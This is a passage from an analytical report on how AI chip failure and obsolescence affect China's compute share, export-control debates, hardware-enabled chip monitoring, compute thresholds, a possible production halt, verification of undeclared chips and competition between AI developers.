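Horinger gets 0.48 H100-equivalents from each kilowatt, compared with 1.21 for the GB200. At that efficiency, a Chinese data centre would have about 40% of the computing power of an American one full of GB200s with the same power supply. Xataka concludes that China has enough electricity and is short of chips, the opposite of the West's problem.

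Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and Epoch AI projects 141,000 by early 2028. But Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would fall from 7% of the largest site's capacity to under 3% by early 2028. Xataka reports that Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow but not close this decade, which would require the largest site's capacity to grow much more slowly or larger Chinese sites to open.

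### Why old chips last longer in China

Where newer chips are hard to get, an old chip's rent falls more slowly. The earlier example chip retired after 5.2 years because its rent fell 28% a year. If the rent fell only 10% a year, the chip would stay profitable for 16 years, and its value when new would rise from $22,200 to about $47,800. At a 5% annual failure rate, however, more than half of such chips would break before they became unprofitable.

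Chinese owners are also under less pressure to retire chips to free up power. A limited power supply shortened the example chip's life by 2.3 years, but an owner who has spare electricity, or can't buy a better chip, has no reason to retire the old one early.

Repairs also become more worthwhile. In July 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing banned Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and A100s, citing two such companies in Shenzhen (carried by BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, 2025). According to Wccftech's *Booming China NVIDIA AI GPU Repair Shops Charge As Much As $2,400*, a repair could cost up to $2,400. Few people outside China would pay that to repair an A100 module when a used one cost $1,900 on eBay. But an H100 in China would earn back the $2,400 in about two months if it brought in $1.63 an hour after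 running costs.

The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* cites industry sources, who profit from repairs, as saying that many of these chips had run nonstop for years and were failing at high rates. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* gives a repair rate of up to 500 chips a month. If that covered the whole trade, it would be 6,000 a year, which would suggest ordinary reliability given the roughly 169,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks were smuggled in during 2024. If each of a dozen companies repaired 500 a month, the total would be 72,000 a year, which would suggest much worse reliability. The repair numbers therefore don't establish a failure rate. Both articles draw on the same Reuters report, so they don't confirm each other.

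Even very successful repairs would barely slow the fall in China's share. Cutting permanent failures from 9% to 2% a year would delay the halving in the clean case by less than a month. Repairs would matter much more for China's total computing power, because 85% of its chips would still work after eight years instead of 49%.

Scarcity also weakens the controls over time, because it makes smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

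### The dispute over selling older chips

Supporters of H200 sales argue that China will get AI chips from someone, and that it's better for American companies to earn the money. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. He also wanted AI systems around the world to run on American technology, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The US government takes 25% of sales, which would be about $600 million on the $2.4 billion Nvidia reported.

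Critics respond that the chips would add a lot of computing power to a country that has little. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would increase China's end-of-2025 stock by almost a third, and all 879,000 chips covered by the licences would increase it by close to half.

The supporters' argument works best if each American chip replaces a Chinese one, but at present most would probably add to China's supply. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company can't make enough chips to meet demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, says in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei's published plans implied a gap of 17 times by 2027.

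But Beijing's behaviour gives supporters some evidence. It has restricted H200 imports while encouraging companies to use domestic chips, presumably because it thinks imports would weaken Chinese chipmakers in the long run. Imports could do this by slowing the development of software for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes this software as unstable and poorly documented, and developers who can get Nvidia chips have less reason to help improve it. Some licensed chips would also replace smuggled ones. Grey-market demand seemed to fall after the US lifted its restriction on the H20.

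A chip's age is a poor guide to what it can do, though both sides often describe the chips on offer as old or outdated. The H20 is newer than the H100, but the nearly 1.5 million H20s that China imported before the 2025 restriction amount to only 220,000 H100-equivalents by computing speed. However, each H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. For the part of inference that is limited by memory, those H20s could therefore do as much work as about 1.75 million H100s, nearly as much as Epoch AI's figures imply for all of China at the end of 2025.

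Deccan Chronicle reports that the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips when the US allowed its sale to China. For a Chinese buyer, though, the relevant comparison is with Huawei's chips. The H200 performs about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, which is what Huawei expects from the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027. Tom's Hardware lists the H200 at 4 quadrillion, but that figure appears to include a shortcut that skips zeros and doesn't help with most work. On either figure, the H200, a 2023 design, would be at least as fast as one of Huawei's main new chips in 2027.

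Customers outside China weren't treating Hopper chips as obsolete either, since H100 rental prices rose by about a third between January and October 2026. A better test for a licence is how much the chips would add to the buyer's capacity for a particular kind of work, and whether the buyer could get that capacity elsewhere.

### From computing power to model quality

A falling share of the world's chips doesn't directly lead to worse AI models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the US and its allies as dominant in semiconductors but puts their AI models at parity with China's.

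*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress found a larger but still modest gap between American and Chinese models. The institute found that American developers' 16-fold advantage in training compute should put them about 13 months ahead, but their actual lead is about 6.5 months. It attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this aggressively or maliciously.

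The stock model also can't predict how developers will divide their chips. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. That is less than half the institute's ratio for training. The training ratio depends on how many chips each developer can use for one model and how many it needs to serve customers. A country with a small stock could still train a leading model by giving one developer a large part of it, leaving less for everyone else.

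As a rough illustration, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so the institute's estimate implies that each doubling of the American advantage adds a little over three months to China's lag. If training compute were proportional to total chip stock, a complete one-year cut-off would increase that advantage 2.6-fold and add about four and a half months to the lag, or about half that if distillation kept recovering half the gap. If American developers prevented distillation, the lag could grow from 6.5 months to 13 without any change in either country's chip stock.

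## How chip replacement affects monitoring, compute thresholds and agreements

Export controls are meant to keep chips out of a country, but governments can also use chips to limit what anyone does with AI, wherever the chips are. They could require monitoring features in new chips, place legal duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations, or agree to pause AI chip production. Chips that already exist complicate each of these policies, so it matters how long those chips last.

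### Controls built into new chips

A location check is one of the simplest built-in controls. Each chip holds a secret key that identifies it. A server in a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs the message with its key and returns it, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because busy networks also cause delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow down the location by combining delays from several servers, but doesn't treat network checks as sufficient on their own.

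According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), these checks rely on features that advanced chips already have, and will reportedly appear first on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Suppose that from some date every new chip has a working control and no older chip does. Using the earlier formula for the age of the stock, the share of computing power that the controls cover after t years is

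coverage = 1 − exp(−(g + δ)t)

where g is the continuous growth rate of the stock and δ is the failure rate.

| Growth per year | δ | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 0 | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 3.3 times | 0.30 | 78% | 95% | over 99% |
| 2.5 times | 0.05 | 62% | 86% | 98% |
| 1.3 times | 0 | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 1.3 times | 0.05 | 27% | 46% | 71% |
| 1.3 times | 0.30 | 43% | 68% | 89% |

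*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) attributes rising coverage to the replacement of old chips. At recent growth rates, though, most new chips add to the stock rather than replace old ones, so coverage would rise almost as fast if old chips never failed. Shorter chip lives speed up coverage much more when growth is slow. If the stock grows 1.3-fold a year, raising the annual failure rate from 5% to 30% cuts the time to 90% coverage from 7.4 years to 4.1.

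### Why high coverage can mislead

Even if a high share of chips have controls, the number without them can still be dangerous. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 does 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so about 32,000 of them can do 10^26 in the same time, a threshold regulators have used to identify the largest models.

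A 10^26 run in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, which is less than 0.1% of the world's stock if that stock is 50 million H100-equivalents when the controls start. Suppose the stock then grows 2.5-fold a year and 5% of chips fail each year. After four years the controls would cover 98% of the world's computing power, but the uncovered 2% would still amount to 41 million H100-equivalents. No single developer could gather all of those chips. But a developer that already had 100,000 uncovered H100s could keep completing 10^26 runs within 90 days for 23 years if 5% of its chips failed each year, or for nearly four years if 30% did. After that, it could still do the run, but more slowly.

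In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory, and that inspectors examine a random sample of chips for signs of a forbidden training run. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might not support this, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. Shavit concluded that these chips limit how small a training run inspectors could reliably detect, but expected them to matter less as hardware improves.

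That expectation is reasonable if the aim is to monitor only the most advanced models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing used for such models doubles about every six months. At that pace, the largest run would grow 64-fold in three years, while a group of old chips would stay the same size. But if the concern is a particular dangerous ability, old chips can become more useful, because better algorithms reach it with less computing. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same 32,000 chips, minus those that had failed, could train a model that would originally have needed about 2.3 × 10^27 operations.

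### What proposals assume about older chips

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop sufficiently secure controls. Ansari cites the same report for the estimate that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Four years is more than enough for 90% of chips to have the controls if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, but much too short if it grows 1.3-fold.

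The time spent developing chip controls may do more harm than the slow replacement of old chips. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, an 18-month delay almost quadruples the number without controls when the programme starts. CNAS therefore suggests introducing controls in stages, beginning with software updates that tie an exported chip to the terms of its licence. Later chips would show visible signs of tampering, and eventually chips would resist it. Starting early with weak controls could cover many more chips than waiting for strong ones, though a capable government might defeat the weaker controls.

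*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which the countries that make the most advanced chips could require new chips to support location checks and remote enforcement. In one version, a chip would slow down or stop working unless it kept receiving approval. The requirement would not cover chips made earlier.

A retrofit could bring some of those older chips under control. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe enclosing an existing chip and a small secure processor in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. They put the lead time for more secure new chips at two to five years, including the time those chips take to become a large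 part of the stock. A retrofit could therefore be faster, but inspectors would first have to find the old chips and get physical access to them. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* adds that retrofitting gets harder as more chips without controls enter use.

Cooperative owners could also use counters already built into their chips. The H100's counters record operations and data transfers, and Ansari suggests adapting them to measure training compute. But Ansari rates this as the weakest option against a determined cheat, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. It could work quite well for domestic regulation of companies that mostly obey the law.

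### The US chip-security bills

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42–0 in March 2026. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes the bill as requiring location verification, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that companies wouldn't have to include location tracking or remote shut-off. The committee's text supports ZDNet Korea's reading. Periodic on-site audits would also qualify as a security mechanism, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

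That flexibility helps with older chips, because an auditor can count an A100 as easily as the newest Rubin. It also makes the law easier to evade. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move illegal chips before a scheduled visit, and wants inspections at random times. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. According to ZDNet Korea, the department could waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness.

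The text that Rehman quotes applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The requirement apparently would not cover chips that were already in foreign data centres and stayed there, or any chips kept in the United States. If 28% of new computing power went abroad, in line with past sales, the law would cover about 17% of the world's computing power after a year of 2.5-fold growth. That might be enough to deter smuggling, the bill's purpose, but it would be far too little to verify a global agreement.

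The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. They had also agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Congress still had to pass the package.

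Before the law required it, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are. An industry group that includes Nvidia had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Tracking software could presumably cover some chips that customers already own, but buyers of smuggled chips are unlikely to install it.

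Under another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, people who report smuggling could receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. A tip can lead investigators to a chip of any age, so this approach doesn't depend on replacing old hardware.

### What a fixed threshold costs to reach

A compute threshold places extra duties on a developer who trains a model with more than a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act sets this number at 10^25. According to Ansari, some researchers recommend raising it to 10^26. US Executive Order 14110 used that higher level for reporting requirements until the government revoked the order in January 2025.

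At 40% utilization, 10^26 operations take 69.4 million H100-hours. This table multiplies those hours by the hourly rent for an H100, using one-year contract prices from SemiAnalysis' survey where the survey gives a date.

| Rent per H100-hour | Cost of 10^25 | Cost of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (October 2025) | $12 million | $118 million |
| $2.00 | $14 million | $139 million |
| $2.40 (April 2026) | $17 million | $167 million |
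| $3.00 | $21 million | $208 million |

These figures cover only the final training run. Staff, data, experiments and failed runs cost extra, and a 90-day rental might cost more per hour than a one-year contract.

If rents fell at 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, the earlier central estimate of hardware progress, a run that costs $139 million today would cost $43 million in three years and $20 million in five. The cost would fall tenfold in about six years, or in ten years at the slow end of the plausible range and a little over three at the fast end.

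Cheaper hardware may make a compute threshold less expensive to reach over a decade, but a chip shortage can reverse this for months or years. Between October 2025 and April 2026, rising contract rents for chips added almost $50 million to the cost of a 10^26-operation training run.

Long-lived chips can make a threshold cheaper to reach after a shortage ends. If a glut pushed H100 rents down to $0.85 an hour, the floor estimated earlier, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $59 million. An owner whose H100s would otherwise sit idle would pay only their running cost, or about $26 million at $0.37 an hour. Frequent failures would remove some of this cheap capacity, so the cost of reaching a threshold would fall a little more slowly. Rapid obsolescence would make it fall faster by lowering the cost of each operation.

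### Hardware progress and algorithmic progress

Cheaper chips and better algorithms both lower the cost of advanced AI, but they create opposite problems for a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that cheaper hardware doesn't change how much computing a given ability requires. A model trained with 10^26 operations poses the same risk whether the run cost $139 million or $43 million, but more developers can afford the lower price, so the rules cover more of them.

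Algorithmic progress lets a developer train a model to the same ability with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A threshold of 10^26 operations would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

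| After one year | Operations needed | Cost at the central hardware trend |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the same threshold | 10^26 | $93 million |
| Reaching the same ability | 3.3 × 10^25 | $31 million |

The table starts from a cost of $139 million. Better algorithms account for most of the fall in the cost of reaching a given ability. Scher and Thiergart use a lower estimate of hardware progress, 1.3-fold a year, which would make the hardware's contribution even smaller. The threefold figure is also uncertain, and algorithms may improve at different rates for different abilities.

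A regulator therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before updating it. It could raise the threshold as chips get cheaper, to keep small developers exempt, or lower it as algorithms improve, to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability. If the aim is to cover only the handful of largest training runs, the threshold would have to rise about fourfold a year, since the compute used in those runs doubles every six months. Falling chip prices can't justify an increase that fast, because most of the growth comes from developers spending more.

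The EU's law lets the European Commission update its threshold in response to "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but doesn't set a formula. The American order told the Commerce Secretary to update its thresholds and gave no further details. Ansari counts the lack of an automatic adjustment as a weakness. But an automatic rule could raise the threshold even while compute is getting more expensive. If a government had raised a 10^26 threshold by 49% a year from October 2025 to match hardware progress, the threshold would have been 22% higher by April 2026. Rents had risen 41% by then, so the cost of reaching the threshold would have gone from $118 million to about $203 million. A regular review of actual rents would avoid this, provided the regulator acts on what it finds.

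### If countries agreed to stop making AI chips

An international agreement could also halt chip production. Scher and Thiergart think tracking the supply chain, including the specialised lithography machines that chip factories need, could prevent secret production for years. With no new chips, the world's stock would shrink only as chips failed or owners scrapped them. This table leaves out scrapping, and its last row uses the earlier example in which failures speed up after five years.

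| Failure rate | Time for the stock to halve | Still working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 82% |
| 5% a year | 14 years | 61% |
| 9% a year | 7.7 years | 41% |
| 30% a year (*GATE*) | 2.3 years | 5% |
| 5% for five years, then 20% | 7.2 years | 29% |

Chip lifetimes matter far more here than for export controls or built-in features, because growth in the stock no longer masks differences in how long chips last. But even if chips wore out at a continuous rate of 30% a year, a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would still contain 2.5 million after ten years, enough for 77 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. An agreement that relied on old chips wearing out would also need to limit their use for a very long time.

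The last row deserves more weight than usual. After several years of rapid growth, most chips would be young when production stopped, with an average age of about a year. A defect that appeared after four or five years, like the corroding resistors on the Titan supercomputer, would then affect much of the world's stock at about the same time.

Unused chips may last longer than busy ones. Suppose a government has 100,000 H100s and needs 32,000 of them running. If 5% of the running chips failed each year, it would lose 1,600 a year, so the other 68,000 would last as spares for more than 40 years if none failed in storage. Some probably would, because moisture and corrosive gases can damage stored electronics, and the failure records covered earlier don't include long-term storage. Even so, the halving times in the table could be too short for an owner who stores chips carefully.

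A production halt would also stop obsolescence, so rents would no longer fall for that reason and might rise as chips broke. If the rent on the earlier example chip stayed at $2.00 an hour forever, the chip would be worth about $95,000 under the value formula, compared with $22,200 when rents fall 28% a year. The higher value would encourage owners to repair chips and thieves to steal them. Chips would be worth much less if owners were banned from using them for most profitable work.

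A worldwide halt would also keep each country's share of the world's computing power fixed, apart from differences in failures and repairs. A country that stockpiled chips before the halt could therefore gain a lasting advantage, whereas stockpiling before an export ban only delays the decline in its share. Announcing the halt long in advance would encourage countries to buy as many chips as they could.

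Better algorithms could more than make up for failed chips. If algorithms kept getting three times as efficient each year, the world's effective training capacity would still grow 2.9-fold a year with 5% of chips failing annually, and 2.2-fold with the 30% in *GATE*. Algorithmic progress might slow, since researchers need chips for their experiments, but a halt would have to slow it enormously before chip failures outweighed it.

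### Finding undeclared chips

An agreement that limits training can fail if one party hides enough chips. Shavit proposes counting chips as factories make them and recording every later owner in a directory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at the precision needed for efficient training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) combines unique chip identifiers, inspections of declared data centres and continuous monitoring of chip factories.

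This works much better for future chips than for existing ones. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's Hopper shipments outside China was about 300,000 above the company's own figure of 4 million. That is a small error for an estimate of the world's stock, but 300,000 H100s could do nine training runs of 10^26 operations at once. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' sales records and a physical count to tell whether that many chips were missing. Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking existing chips before any agreement, and to encourage owners of small numbers to keep them in large shared data centres.

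Failures make such a directory harder to trust. An honest owner of a million H100s would report about 20,000 dead chips in a year at a 2% failure rate, or 86,000 at 9%. Both rates are plausible, so a dishonest owner with a true rate of 2% could report 9% and move the other 66,000 working chips to a secret site. Shavit suggests an investigation when an owner loses an unusually large number of chips. A stronger rule would make owners hand over each dead chip so that inspectors could match its serial number and destroy the chip. Shorter chip lives would make both this rule and the directory harder to maintain.

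The other approach is to search for the places where hidden chips run. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers chips hidden at secret sites, in the declared server rooms of known data centres, and in rooms that supposedly contain no chips. It suggests using satellites and tracking purchases of data-centre equipment to find secret sites, and inspections for the other two cases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds infrared images, suppliers' records and checks of building plans for hidden rooms.

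Old chips are easier to find this way because they need more electricity for the same work. The next table shows what a secret site would need in order to do 10^26 operations in 90 days, based on the earlier server power figures and excluding cooling.

| Chip | Number needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 103,000 | 96 MW |
| H100 | 32,000 | 47 MW |
| GB200 | 12,900 | 27 MW |

A cheat who couldn't get new chips would need more space and produce more heat, but could spread the chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, and that developers will learn to train one model across many such clusters. If splitting the work took 30% more compute, as in their example, nine clusters of 5,000 H100s could complete the run in 90 days. Each cluster would draw about 7 MW before cooling. Scher and Thiergart expect searches for buildings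 to find sites with more than 50,000 chips. For smaller sites, they prefer to track the chips.

The people involved in a secret data centre may be harder to hide than the building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers, because such a data centre needs researchers, operators, hardware suppliers and cooling technicians. Using older hardware could increase the risk of exposure, since someone has to keep repairing it.

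## How depreciation affects competition between AI developers

An AI developer's lead in computing power depends on chips that fail and that newer chips outperform. Some people expect the constant need for new chips to favour the richest companies in a race between developers. Others expect fast turnover to wipe out early leads, which would give followers more reason to keep racing. Fear of getting stuck with outdated chips might also make buyers hold back, slowing everyone down, or cheap old chips might let more developers compete. A simple model helps test these claims because failures and obsolescence affect a lead differently.

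### A model of two developers

Suppose a leader has L working chips and a follower has F, both counted in H100-equivalents. Each buys N chips a year and loses a fraction δ of its stock to failures, so

dL/dt = N − δL

dF/dt = N − δF

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(L − F)/dt = −δ(L − F)

The gap shrinks at the failure rate δ, because the leader has more chips and so loses more of them. At δ = 0.05, the gap takes 14 years to halve. But if the leader's stock grows at a continuous rate g, the gap as a share of that stock shrinks at the much faster rate g + δ.

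If a leader has 400,000 H100-equivalents and a follower has 100,000, the leader's stock is four times as large. This table shows how that ratio changes if the follower then matches all the leader's purchases.

| Growth of leader's stock per year | δ | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| 2.5 times | 0.30 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
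| 1.3 times | 0.05 | 2.22 | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| 1.3 times | 0.30 | 1.75 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| None | 0.05 | 3.49 | 3.11 | 2.82 |
| None | 0.30 | 2.25 | 1.70 | 1.44 |

At recent growth rates, a follower that matches the leader's purchases nearly catches up within two years, whether or not chips last long. As with export controls, chip lifetimes matter much more when growth is slow.

Matching the leader is a demanding assumption, though. In the first row, the follower has to buy about 633,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, more than six times what it owns. If it buys only a fraction p of what the leader buys, and starts with a fraction s of the leader's stock, then

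F/L = p − (p − s) × exp(−(g + δ)t)

The ratio of two developers' chip stocks moves towards the ratio of their purchases, and it moves faster when chips turn over faster. If the leader starts with a fourfold lead, a follower that buys half as much cuts that lead to 2.5-fold in a year and eventually to twofold. A follower that buys only a quarter as much stays at a quarter of the leader's stock, however quickly chips fail. Fast turnover therefore erodes an early lead only if the follower buys more than the leader relative to its existing stock. It also quickly shrinks the stock of a leader that stops buying.

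Hardware progress makes a leader's past chip purchases cheaper for a follower to match. At the older estimate of progress, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a dollar spent a year later buys 38% more computing speed. At $37,000 for a GB200, the 300,000 H100-equivalents that separate the two developers would cost about $4.4 billion today, $3.2 billion in a year and $1.7 billion in three years. The leader can buy at the lower prices too, so waiting gives the follower no advantage on new purchases.

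Hardware progress also makes stocks grow without more spending. If both developers spent the same constant amount each year, their stocks would eventually grow 38% a year and the relative gap would halve every 22 months. With no progress and constant stocks, halving the gap would take 14 years. Obsolescence erodes a lead far more than chip failures do, as long as prices fall. In 2026 they often didn't, and a follower that waited from October 2025 to April 2026 to rent H100s paid 41% more.

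In *Entry, Exit and the Rate of Technical Change*, Samaniego (2007) similarly found that across 18 countries, more companies entered and left the industries whose capital goods improved fastest. This supports the idea that fast progress makes companies' positions less secure, but those industries are only loosely comparable to AI, which has a handful of leading developers and one dominant chip supplier.

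### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

One developer's lead in computing power can grow in absolute terms while shrinking in relative terms, as OpenAI's lead over Anthropic did in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Anthropic's rose from 209,000 to between 1.1 and 1.3 million, depending on how many of its chips were Amazon's. OpenAI's lead grew from 175,000 H100-equivalents to at least 440,000, but the ratio of its total to Anthropic's fell from 1.8 to between 1.3 and 1.6.

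Anthropic gained in relative terms because it added more computing power for its size. Chip failures contributed almost nothing to this gain. At 5% a year, they would have narrowed the original gap by about 9,000.

These estimates are uncertain because the one for Anthropic in 2025 relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. But they are broadly consistent with reported cloud spending. OpenAI spent 2.7 times as much as Anthropic in 2024 and 2.4 times as much in 2025.

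Both companies rent nearly all their chips, so they can also lose computing power when a contract ends. If a developer can't renew a four-year contract, its stock of chips shrinks just as it would if the chips failed after four years. But in early 2026, AI developers were renewing their H100 contracts, which protected their positions and left fewer chips for newcomers.

### Does constant rebuying favour rich companies?

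A rich company can clearly afford to buy chips every year more easily than a poor one, but it is less clear whether short chip lives are the reason companies have to buy that often.

In the first row of the table, the leader buys 633,000 H100-equivalents, of which only about 33,000 replace failed chips. Even at *GATE*'s 30% failure rate, replacements would be only about a quarter of purchases. The other chips expand the leader's stock, and they would cost as much even if chips lasted forever. If growth stopped, the leader would spend about $0.3 billion a year on replacements at a 5% failure rate and $1.8 billion at 30%, and short chip lifetimes would then be a real burden on poorer rivals.

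Cheap credit, another advantage of rich companies, actually matters less when chips have short lives, as the earlier hourly costs showed.

The argument applies most strongly to obsolescence. A developer whose chips all still work may have to buy new ones because its rivals have them, as Rajgopal warned. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, add that the biggest investors have increased their spending much faster than everyone else, and that some of them design their own chips and probably pay less for them. In the model, both lower p, the follower's purchases as a fraction of the leader's, which would let the leader keep or extend its lead no matter how fast the hardware turns over.

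### Do buyers hold back?

Microsoft is the best-documented case of a buyer slowing down partly because chips become obsolete. In the second half of 2024, it gave up some data-centre sites that it had planned to lease. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained why in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Satya Nadella*). Nvidia had started releasing new chip generations faster, and each needed different power and cooling. Nadella didn't want to "get stuck for four or five years of depreciation on one generation", so he preferred to spread purchases over several years.

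The effect on Microsoft was substantial. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who took part in the interview, had cut his forecast for the company's 2028 capacity from 12–13 gigawatts to about 9.5.

Obsolescence was only one of Nadella's reasons. He also wanted data centres in more countries, and he didn't want to build a business around a single customer, OpenAI. We can't tell how much Microsoft would have built if chips had improved more slowly.

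Microsoft's caution mostly changed who owned the chips and did not clearly slow the industry. According to Dylan Patel, Google, Meta, Oracle and in some cases Amazon took the sites Microsoft had dropped. By the time of the interview, Microsoft was renting capacity from neoclouds such as Nebius and Lambda.

Waiting is also expensive when chips are scarce. The H100 system in Zeoli's calculation cost $40,000 in 2023 and earned $32,500 in its first year after running costs. A buyer who waited a year for a 28% better deal would have saved about $11,000, and the extra year at the end of the system's life might have added $12,000. Together, these gains are less than the first-year income the buyer would have lost. Fear of obsolescence should deter buyers much more in a glut, when a system earns less in its first year.

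### Do cheap old chips spread capabilities?

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects that occur when the same amount of money buys a better model each year. The *access effect* lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the *performance effect* lets every developer build a better model with the same budget. Large investors also benefit from the performance effect, so they can stay ahead while older capabilities spread to other developers.

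Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on each training run and another spends $10 million. Each year, hardware improves by 38% and algorithms become three times as efficient. After about 3.2 years, the smaller developer can train a model as good as today's billion-dollar one. By then, the larger developer's newest run is equivalent to 100 times as much computing as the smaller developer's. Without any hardware progress, the smaller developer would need about 4.2 years, so cheaper chips speed up the spread of capabilities by about a year.

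Better algorithms often matter more than newer chips. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop. They also report that chip price-performance doubled about every two years, which explains only a factor of four over that period. The remaining factor of 50 must come from better algorithms, lower-precision arithmetic and other changes.

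An AI developer can lose its lead if better performance stops being useful. For example, software could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later leaders had little room to improve and others could catch up. In a direct contest such as financial trading, however, even a small lead can remain valuable.

Used chips add to the access effect only if they are both working and cheap. Frequent failures would destroy them before smaller developers could buy them, while rapid obsolescence would make them cheap. Short-lived hardware can therefore spread capabilities or prevent their spread, depending on why it is short-lived. Rental prices for old chips were rising in 2026, so this argument applies better to a possible glut than to the current market. Developers can also use someone else's model through an online service, or download an open-weight model, without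 buying any training chips.

### Durable capital as a barrier to entry

The economics paper *Exit Barriers are Entry Barriers* (Eaton and Lipsey, 1980) argues that how well capital keeps competitors out depends on how long it lasts.

In a market that can support only one factory, an owner whose factory has many years left will keep producing even if a competitor enters, so a newcomer expects losses and stays away. When the factory is nearly worn out, the owner has less reason to stay, and a newcomer could build its own factory and take the market. The owner can prevent this by replacing the factory early. Eaton and Lipsey find that a company protecting its position may replace its capital sooner, maintain it better, or choose longer-lasting capital than would minimise its costs.

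If a dominant AI developer replaced chips that would last five years every four years to defend against competitors, it would spend 25% more a year on hardware. An outsider might mistake this for rapid obsolescence.

The textbook chapter *Short-Run Commitment, Fixed Costs, and Natural Monopolies* explains that, in this model, the established company's advantage shrinks to nothing as its commitment gets shorter. Short-lived chips should then make the market easier to enter, whereas the argument about constant rebuying suggests they make it harder.

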